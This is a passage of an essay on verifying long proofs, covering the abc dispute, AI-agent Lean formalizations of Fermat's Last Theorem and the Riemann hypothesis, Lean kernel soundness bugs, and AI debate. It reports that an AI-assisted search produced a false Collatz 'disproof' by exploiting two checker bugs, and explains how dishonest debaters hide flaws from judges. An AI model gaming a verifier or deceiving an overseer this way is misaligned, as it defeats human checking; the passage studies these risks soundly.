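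The natural remedy is to divide the step into smaller ones until the disagreement comes down to a single line. Both formalization efforts have tried this, but they divided the step in different places. Mochizuki inserted a statement called "3.11.5", which isn't named in the published papers. LANA arrived at (9-1), its own account of what the argument requires. Finding out how the two statements are related would take an understanding of the step that both sides accept, and there isn't one. Lean can't provide it because, as Topaz points out, only people can judge whether the definitions and statements are the right ones.

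Timothy Chow argues in the comments on Woit's blog that if Mochizuki has a correct proof, then someone who understands it and knows Lean well can turn it into a formal proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture takes only a line or two to state, so anyone could confirm that Lean had proved the right theorem and accept the result without having to agree about labels or copies.

If Mochizuki is wrong, formalization has much less to offer. Chow points out that Mochizuki could blame any failure on the people doing the formalizing or on Lean. A formal disproof of the abc conjecture would settle the dispute, but Chow doubts that anyone believes there is one. If the conjecture is true, no formal method can show that a particular text lacks the ingredients of a proof. Chow also wrote that he saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side considered formalization feasible and worthwhile. Mochizuki's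 progress report has since made that observation out of date, but it doesn't affect the rest of Chow's argument.

A narrower result could still help. LANA plans to refine the remaining points until it can write them in Lean, and to keep talking to Mochizuki as it does. If he agreed in advance that a formal version of (9-1) was what his proof needs, both sides would learn something about the step from a proof or refutation of that statement. If he said that the formal version misrepresented the theory, they would again be arguing about what the step means.

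## The machine-checked proofs of 2026

Three weeks after Project LANA presented its interim report, a group of AI agents started to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted for three decades. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written a complete formal proof of the theorem. Axiom's proof of the classification followed in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November.

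### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029. Its goal for that period is to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which it assumes for now. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company who also runs a group at Columbia University, set out to see how far Claude could get in formalizing the theorem.

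The run lasted from 7 to 17 August. According to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise only commented occasionally on priorities. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Mathlib is less than a fifth as long.

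The argument is a simplified version of Wiles's. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. These numbers give an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), of the same form as the one that links the abc conjecture to IUT. Wiles's method shows that this curve is modular, which means that a highly symmetric function, called a modular form, encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has when we compare only the remainders of its two sides after division by a prime. Barry Mazur's work shows that the curve meets a condition required by a theorem of Ken Ribet. Ribet's theorem then gives a modular form of a much simpler type, but no forms of that type exist, so the original equation has no such solution.

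Claude's first attempts failed. Dozens of agents worked at once. After some early success, they lost track of what they had proved and what they still needed, and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

The run that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. The Columbia group's account, DAPLab (2026), describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Work is divided into cards, each holding one theorem statement and, later, its proof. The cards are nodes in a dependency graph that all the agents share. An agent can prove a card by assuming the statements of the cards below it, even if those are not yet proved. Once they are, the platform marks the upper card as proved. So an agent with no memory of the project's history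 could look at the graph, pick a statement without a proof and start work. Each statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find results they could reuse.

Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Someone who uses a lemma needs only its statement, so Lean can check a new proof without processing the proofs of the lemmas it uses. This saved a lot of computing in a project with 30,000 theorems.

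At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, the agents proved the last open statement. Every card that depended on it closed within seconds, including the one for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Bad statements and a premature "Proved"

Flyspeck's contributors worked on statements they had agreed on with Hales. On Prove2Me the agents wrote the statements themselves, so a card could contain a false statement. Lean would never accept a proof of one, but agents could waste days looking for it. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.

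These reviews sometimes went wrong in ways a human referee would recognize. One agent argued in general terms that a lemma held, and another found a counterexample by working out a specific case. About an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer had assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by a number r. This fails even on a twelve-hour clock, where 1 and 5 are different but multiplying either by 3 gives 3. It also fails for the maps in that lemma, so the lemma was false as written, and the reviewer decided to post a correction. A journal might have printed a mistake like this, but in a Lean project it could only waste time.

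Prove2Me checks each card separately against the statements of the cards below it, so its "Proved" mark did not guarantee that the cards fitted together without circular dependencies or extra axioms. Somebody still had to confirm that. Twenty-five minutes after the last card closed, a team member asked whether the whole theorem was formalized. A Claude agent answered that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

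The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. That build fails unless the theorem rests on exactly Lean's three standard axioms and the files contain no "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. The team then ran two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches a reference statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions, and nanoda, a separate version of Lean's kernel written in Rust, accepted the whole proof.

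The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains only the special cases of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems that it needs, and the project's developers warn in the documentation against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems. These restrictions don't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem. Its statement mentions only whole numbers and powers, so even a badly wrong definition of "modular" within the proof could not have made the kernel accept a false conclusion. The classification of finite simple groups has less of this protection because its statement has to define every family and every sporadic group.

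Dividing the work so finely had drawbacks. Agents proved each card in isolation, so they often proved the same things again. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude estimated that a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 meant repairing 5,672 files individually. The files would not be accepted into Mathlib as they stand, and no mathematician has refereed them as mathematics.

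The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) took the term from a recent book about Lean. Lines of code per printed page roughly measure it. This ratio is about 600 for the odd order theorem, 2,900 for Axiom's classification and 100,000 for Fermat's Last Theorem, counting only Wiles's 129 pages. The last figure is high partly because of the duplication, but mostly because those 129 pages depend on a large literature that the agents also had to formalize.

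Buzzard told Anthropic that such techniques could find errors in the existing literature and reduce referees' work. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That seems right for a theorem with a well-studied proof. People can learn more by formalizing literature that fewer of them have read closely, as the 34 noteworthy problems in Axiom's run suggest. A formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry thousands of pages long, followed in November.

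The Fermat run used about six billion tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), far more than an ordinary budget allows. But Anthropic's researchers also tried Prove2Me with three consumer subscriptions to Claude. In three days the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude's agents had a published argument to follow for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom's agents had one for the classification. Nobody had an accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

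The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. When s is 2, the sum is about 1.645. The sum makes sense only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at every negative even number. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

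These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million is at most about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his website. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) says he had worked on the problem in earnest since 6 October and reached the proof in mid-November. The files contain 17,374,215 lines of Lean, and he published no version for human readers. Some press reports put the argument at 250,000 pages, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he apologized for a joke about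 that figure, so the line count is a safer measure of the proof's length.

In *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the Hindustan Times expected the necessary checks, such as whether the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, to take weeks. They took about a day, partly because others had already done the hardest one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of their work for Mathlib.

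In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Since n can be 0, the numbers −2(n + 1) are exactly the negative even integers. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one there. The condition that s is not 1 makes clear that this value doesn't matter. Anyone who knows the definition of the zeta function can check the statement in a few minutes. The people who wrote it also could not have tailored it to Alpöge's proof.

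### What the certificate covers

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length. It certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published records of his own checks. Together these efforts covered most of the ways in which Adams had said a formal proof can mislead:

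| What could have gone wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The files might not compile | Dozens of people recompiled them, and Sutherland compiled all 175,187 without an error |
| An extra axiom might assume the result | Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The theorem might not be the Riemann hypothesis | Two separate tools matched it with Mathlib's statement |
| Code in the files might tamper with the check | The communities exported the proof as plain data and checked that |
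| Lean's kernel might have a bug | They ran other checkers, including con-leche and con-ron |

The fourth row is there because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean reads them. The exported version contains only the proof, so there is nothing to run. The tools con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they never accept an incorrect proof, though these guarantees depend on assumptions of their own. Sutherland also ran nanoda, which took about 28 minutes, and lean4lean, another separate checker.

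The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says that his method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to count, for instance, the primes that end in 7. According to the Hong Kong report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026), Sutherland's checks also covered the generalized hypothesis, but not the hypothesis for wider classes of L-functions. Alpöge expects to prove a further extension with more time.

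### A proof that nobody fully understands

Alpöge traces the idea to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a statement like the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov showed that there can't be too many solutions by using a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, if each counts as many times as it repeats. So if a polynomial of degree 100 has a zero that repeats ten times at every solution, there are at most ten solutions.

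Derivatives can detect repeated zeros. For example, x² has a double zero at 0, and its derivative, 2x, is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary primes. In the announcement, which the blog thezvi quotes, Alpöge says that a chain of "theta lifts" does the same job as derivatives. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, so a count up to a million would need a thousand.

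This is a sketch of a strategy, and Alpöge warns against relying on it. He says he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. In a footnote he admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was glad somebody had solved the problem but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains some of the methods.

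The referees of the Kepler conjecture understood the proof's strategy but could not check all the details. Here several programs have checked every detail, but no one can yet explain the strategy in full. The programs' checks give much better evidence that the theorem is true, but they don't show which ideas made the proof work or where else those ideas might apply. People wanted a proof largely to learn those things. Terence Tao of UCLA, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. In The Week's press round-up *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the AI-generated proof is mathematics at all and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of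 Everest.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof, without AI. Masullo had shared a draft with other mathematicians months earlier. It is 940 pages long, and thezvi reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready and says it has a number of problems. If he finishes it, specialists will have to referee it, probably for years. Mathematicians no longer need his manuscript to be confident that the hypothesis is true, but they might still learn more from it than from the Lean files, even if it has gaps.

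The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to give Alpöge the money. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the institute counted the release of the Lean files as publication, it could not award the prize before late November 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic and told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), last revised on 4 December, describes the hypothesis as the "most classical and compelling" of the problems on its list.

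### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Understanding AI wrote that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Four months earlier, two checkers did have unnoticed bugs at the same time.

The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes the conjecture involved, the Collatz conjecture. It concerns sequences of positive whole numbers in which each even number is followed by half its value, and each odd number by three times its value plus 1. Starting from 6, the sequence continues 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to the conjecture, the sequence reaches 1 from every starting number.

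On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's statement of a contradiction. Every other statement follows from False, so the disproof did not depend on the Collatz sequence.

Leonardo de Moura explained the cause in a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on a discussion site. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of whole numbers", and the kernel is supposed to reject an expression that uses something of the wrong type. Users can define new types with parameters. A parameter is a phantom if the definition names it but nothing in the data uses it. When a type with a phantom parameter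 appeared inside the definition of another type, the kernel generated an auxiliary type that omitted the parameter. The kernel therefore never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter, and an expression of the wrong type there could lead to a proof of False.

Normally another part of Lean catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. The false disproof used a program to bypass this check and send the definition directly to the kernel. Exporting the proof as plain data would not have helped. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the bug could be exploited even when people used comparator.

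The other checker, nanoda, did check the slot that Lean's kernel ignored, but an unrelated bug made it fail to check the name of a type in one kind of expression. The false disproof had an expression of that kind in that slot, so each program missed the error for a different reason. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the developers had fixed it, a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

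Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura concluded that checking with a second kernel still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it, but that people need to keep both kernels up to date. This is reasonable advice for catching honest mistakes. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000, and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept only one faulty proof in 100 million. The calculation doesn't apply to a proof built to exploit both bugs. It also may not apply to an AI system that keeps submitting attempts until one passes, because such a search can find a bug in a checker instead of a valid proof, even if nobody intends it to.

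Running several checkers also adds less assurance when they share code. The lean4lean program had the same bug as the official kernel because its authors had copied that part of the kernel's design. Separately written programs are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, and Lean now runs a public comparison of checkers written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and C#.

Patrick Hulin found another bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July, though this bug could be exploited only if a malicious program ran alongside the kernel. In August Lean fixed several more, some of which could get past comparator. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug, suggested that people were finding these bugs at the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them. Finding them should make the kernel safer over time, as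 long as people report the bugs they find.

Soon after the Fermat announcement, the security company Trail of Bits found a related weakness. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 marks as a correct proof of the theorem. Lean can evaluate an expression by applying logical definitions or by running compiled code. The two methods gave different results for one operation, which extracts part of a string of text. If the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. Combining the two results gives a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

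The fault was not in the kernel. Using compiled code in a proof adds an axiom that the compiler is correct, and this axiom appears when a reader has Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Alpöge's proof use only the three standard axioms, so neither can have relied on this trick.

None of these cases gives much reason to doubt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By November Lean's developers had fixed the known bugs, and a mistake would have had to get past several separately written checkers, two of them with correctness proofs. Mathematicians also expected the hypothesis to be true, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have surprised them and made them look for a trick. If a checker had wrongly accepted a proof of something mathematicians believed, the error might have taken much longer to find.

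### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move, and another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is about them. Roughly, the problem is whether the motion of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can break down in a finite time, for instance because the speed at some point in the fluid grows without limit.

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the problem. According to Hindustan Times, the result concerns a "forced version" of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Alpöge released work with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, showing that a smooth outside force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down.

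The institute's official description of the prize problem, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements and offers the prize for a proof of any one of them. Two say that smooth motion always continues when there is no outside force. The other two say that it can break down, and they allow any smooth force that meets certain conditions. A proof of breakdown under such a force therefore satisfies the written terms. But many people understood the problem as a question about a fluid with no outside force, and a breakdown that needs a specially designed force doesn't answer that question.

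The force must stay smooth and finite for all time, so it can't push the fluid to infinite speed on its own, and some of the growth must come from the equations themselves. If the force stopped at any moment before the breakdown, the question about a fluid left to itself would be settled too, because the fluid's motion at that moment could be used as the starting point. The two versions therefore differ only if the force has to keep acting right up to the breakdown.

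A proof assistant can't determine which version people meant. A formal statement either lets the author choose a force or sets the force to zero, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of either version. No such dispute arose over the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agreed on its statement and Mathlib already contained a formal version.

On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a new solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. A proof of breakdown with no outside force would answer the question under either reading. A result that was stronger in another way, such as by allowing a wider choice of forces, would not resolve the objection to OpenAI's result.

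## When checking an argument in parts succeeds and when it stalls

The disagreement over the Navier–Stokes problem was about how the theorem should be stated. Most other attempts to check long proofs had different problems. The table below compares them and adds the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Peter Scholze, one of the critics of Mochizuki's proof, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his own.

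| Proof | Who checked it | What counted as a valid step | What stopped or slowed the work | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993–1995 | Referees | One that the referees could follow, with Wiles's help | One step had no proof | Wiles and Taylor repaired the proof |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998–2006 | Twelve referees | One that the referees found convincing | There was too much code to read | Journals published the proof without full certification |
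| Kepler conjecture, 2003–2014 | Two proof assistants | One that a kernel accepts | Formalization took about 20 work-years | A formal proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups, up to 2004 | Authors and referees, paper by paper | One that specialists in that case accepted | Nobody kept track of which cases had finished proofs | Aschbacher and Smith proved the missing case |
| The same classification, 2026 | Lean | One that the kernel accepts | A published proof from 1986 had a false step | Another route, then a formal proof |
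| abc conjecture, since 2012 | A journal's referees, then outside specialists | No shared standard for the disputed step | Readers could not find the reason for one step | No settlement so far |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020–2022 | Lean | One that the kernel accepts | Some of the author's constants were wrong | A formal proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Lean | One that the kernel accepts | AI agents lost track of their own work | A shared dependency graph, then a formal proof |
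| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Several separately written programs | One that every program accepts | Very little, since the checks took about a day | A certified theorem that nobody can fully explain |

### An author who doubted his own proof

Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about liquid vector spaces, a new kind of object meant to let mathematicians use algebraic methods in real analysis. They had managed to write the argument down, but Scholze thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and he still had "some small lingering doubts" (quoted in de Moura, 2025).

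Johan Commelin wanted to formalize the proof in Lean, but he expected the work to take a year or more. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he was afraid that other mathematicians would then dismiss the result, saying they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly that the check was worth doing. Scholze did so in a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020. Corfield (2020) reported the next day, in *The Liquid Tensor Experiment*, that the post explained why Scholze cared about the theorem and wanted a computer to check it.

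The team started by writing the statement of its first target, Theorem 9.4 of Scholze's lecture notes, in Lean. This theorem was the part Scholze was unsure about. On 20 January 2021, less than seven weeks after the challenge, Commelin (2021) told other Lean users in *liquid tensor experiment* that he, Buzzard and Adam Topaz had finished writing the statement. He also said that the work could proceed in two independent strands, one of which was the proof of the theorem.

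Theorem 9.4 is the claim that for every whole number m, there are constants that make a certain system of estimates work for every finite set and every space of a certain kind. Later steps in a proof like this use constants from earlier steps, so a mistake in one step can damage the next. For example, if an earlier step turns out to need a constant of at least 12, and a later step works only when that constant is at most 10, the proof fails.

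Commelin's team announced a formal proof of Theorem 9.4 on 28 May 2021. Some of the constants had needed minor corrections, but Scholze said that this was the kind of oversight he had worried about, and that with very different constants the argument "might have collapsed". The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced that the team had finished the main theorem on 14 July 2022.

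Scholze took part in the work. The team based its detailed outline, the Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), on his lecture notes and copied the final section from them almost word for word. Commelin lists Scholze first among his collaborators in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023). According to de Moura, the team also simplified the proof without ever fully understanding all of it.

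Project LANA, which Commelin and Topaz later joined, has had no such success with the disputed proof of the abc conjecture. Lack of skill with Lean can't explain the difference. Mochizuki's theory is much longer than Scholze's argument, which accounts for some of the delay. Mochizuki's proof may also be wrong, in which case it couldn't have been formalized. But a wrong proof doesn't have to cause a long dispute. If Scholze's constants had been badly wrong, he and the team would have known which estimate had failed.

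### What a check needs

Checkers have to agree on what each step says and what would justify it, but they don't have to understand the proof. Nobody can yet explain what many steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean, but the programs that check it agree because every term has a formal definition and they all apply the same rules. Commelin's team relied on this too when they formalized an argument they only partly understood. Human referees agree less about how much an author may leave out, but this does little harm as long as the author is willing to fill any gap that the strictest reader complains about. In the abc dispute, Mochizuki thinks his proof already contains the justification that his critics say is missing.

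Somebody also has to keep track of which parts are finished. Group theorists didn't, and they announced the classification two decades before one of its cases had a complete proof. The AI agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem failed at first for much the same reason. A good record is not always necessary, since Wiles's referees managed with emails, but it matters more as the number of parts grows. It is also never enough by itself. Everyone in the abc dispute knows exactly which step is in question, and they still disagree. Whoever keeps the record also has to define "finished," because an unpublished typescript and a finished proof can look the same on a list of completed cases.

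The number of people who check a long proof is a poor guide to how well it has been checked. Two referees found the gap in Wiles's proof, whereas twelve missed one in the Kepler proof. Many number theorists have tried to read Mochizuki's papers since 2012, and each new group has got stuck in the same place. Every step needs a competent reader, and preferably a second one who wouldn't overlook the same mistakes. The Kepler referees could not check every step of the computer code. A proof assistant's kernel can, although two kernels accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

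When readers can't follow a step, someone has to break it into smaller ones, and usually only the author can. Wiles and Scholze both did this. The quasithin case of the classification is a partial exception, because Aschbacher and Smith could start again without Mason. Specialists agreed on what the theorem said and knew other ways to try to prove it. Outsiders can't do the same for Corollary 3.12, the disputed step in the abc proof, because they don't know how to prove it.

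Mochizuki has split the step, but the part he has formalized may not include the claim his readers doubt. An author's willingness to divide an argument therefore helps only if the checkers have some say in where to divide it.

It also helps if the conclusion is short enough to inspect. The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement, so nobody argued about what Alpöge had proved. The abc conjecture is just as short, but that doesn't help until somebody has a formal proof. The Liquid Tensor Experiment shows that a check can succeed even when the conclusion is hard to inspect. Its Lean statements take only a few lines, but they depend on many definitions that few mathematicians know. The Lean community's *lean liquid* page directs readers to notes in the project's files on how to read them. Specialists have to inspect a statement like this, and everyone else has to take their word that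 it says the right thing.

### Why theorems survive mistakes

The checkers in these cases found many mistakes in proofs, but almost every theorem turned out to be true. One reason is that mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already have grounds to believe from examples, analogies or partial results.

Another reason is that there is often more than one route to a result. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the steps form a single chain, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they form two separate routes of 50 steps to the same conclusion, the conclusion loses its support only if both routes contain a mistake, which has a chance of (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)², or about 16%.

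In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) asked how this affects a reader's confidence. Their model treats a proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it relies on and the claims that rely on it. The reader goes over the claims repeatedly, believing or disbelieving each one. The reader changes their mind about a claim if they hold the opposite view of most of the claims linked to it. If they believe half of the linked claims and disbelieve the other half, they change their mind half the time.

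If most of the links to a claim support the reader's current view of it, the reader usually keeps that view but sometimes switches by mistake. Let ε be the error rate for a single link and D the size of the majority. The chance of switching is 1/(1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)ᴰ). When ε is 1%, the chance is 1 in 100 for a majority of one, about 1 in 10,000 for a majority of two, and about 1 in a million for a majority of three. So a claim with several supporting links is much more secure than any one link.

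In the model, believing the premises makes a conclusion more credible, and finding the conclusion plausible makes the premises more credible. The second kind of reasoning is called abduction. For example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 does more to reassure people about the axioms than about the sum. Physicists use the model's equations to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Once that tendency is strong enough, the whole magnet suddenly lines up. Viteri and DeDeo expected belief to spread through a proof in the same way.

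They tested the model on 48 proofs written in Coq, from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-colour theorem. A revised version in 2022 added five texts written for people, including Euclid's *Elements*, a university algebra textbook and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal proofs are far more detailed. Euclid's *Elements* has 475 claims in the original and 174,597 in Coq.

With an error rate of 1%, the model's reader reached a degree of belief of 0.94 in the conclusion of Wiles's proof, a network of 142 claims. A chain of 142 steps would have only a 24% chance of being free of mistakes. For the four-colour theorem, with 12,407 claims, the reader's degree of belief was 0.989, but a chain of that length would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of being free of mistakes. In most of the Coq proofs, the reader became more certain of the theorem than of any single link.

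This happens because the networks contain a few claims that many others use, sometimes hundreds of times more than average. These claims create so many routes between distant parts of a proof that the number of routes makes up for the weakness of each one. The networks also divide into clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. A reader can therefore become sure of one cluster while still doubting the rest, much as a referee can be satisfied with one chapter.

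In the model, too much faith in the conclusion can backfire. If abduction is much stronger than deduction, the reader's verdict on the proof depends entirely on what they already thought of the theorem, and even good axioms can't overcome a doubt about it.

The model describes how people come to believe a proof, and it assumes a reader who is more easily persuaded than a logician should be. This reader starts out inclined to believe the proof and treats belief in one premise as support for a conclusion that needs two. Most importantly, all the machine-checked proofs in the data were valid. In the paper's first version, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), Viteri and DeDeo accept that mathematicians could come to believe a faulty proof with plausible consequences "incorrectly but explosively". They suggest that irreparable proofs may have differently shaped networks, but they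 had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. So the model helps explain why confidence in a theorem survives the discovery of a mistake, but it doesn't show that the confidence is justified.

### When nobody can say which step is wrong

Almost all the authors discussed so far wanted their proofs to be correct. An author who only wants to persuade can choose a false conclusion and then divide the argument to hide the mistake. Researchers have studied this problem in connection with debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems.

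In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. One divides its argument into subclaims, and the other picks one it thinks is false. They repeat this until they reach something small enough for the judge to check. An argument with ten subclaims at each of six levels has a million smallest parts, but the judge needs to read only one of them. The method works only if the honest debater can find the false part.

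In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could not work out the answers themselves. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate, even for an expert who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

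A simple example is a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime. Since the smaller factor can't be greater than the number's square root, the dishonest debater splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding out roughly where the factor is. If the honest debater could do that at every split, it could find the exact factor.

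Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because it looks so different from an honest one. They also give a general recipe, in which a debater arguing for a false claim F picks some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using new claims. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

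Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and an expert says that each step is 99% likely to be right. Whether the argument is any good depends on how the mistakes go together:

| How mistakes occur | Chance that a given step is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each step goes wrong independently | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one step is always wrong | 99% | 0% |
| Either every step is wrong or none is | 99% | 99% |

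A judge who asks about the steps one by one gets the same answer in all three cases. An obfuscated argument belongs in the middle row. If one of its 100 steps is false, a judge who reads ten at random has a 90% chance of seeing only correct steps. An honest debater who has to guess which step is false has a 1% chance of being right.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that depends on every step, because honest arguments are often like that too. The honest debater may have a good reason to be suspicious but be unable to explain it. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may sense that an opponent has set one up in a needlessly messy way, but may not be able to justify that feeling to somebody without that experience. Mathematicians are in the same position when they doubt a paper's result but haven't found the mistake.

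Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover–estimator debate

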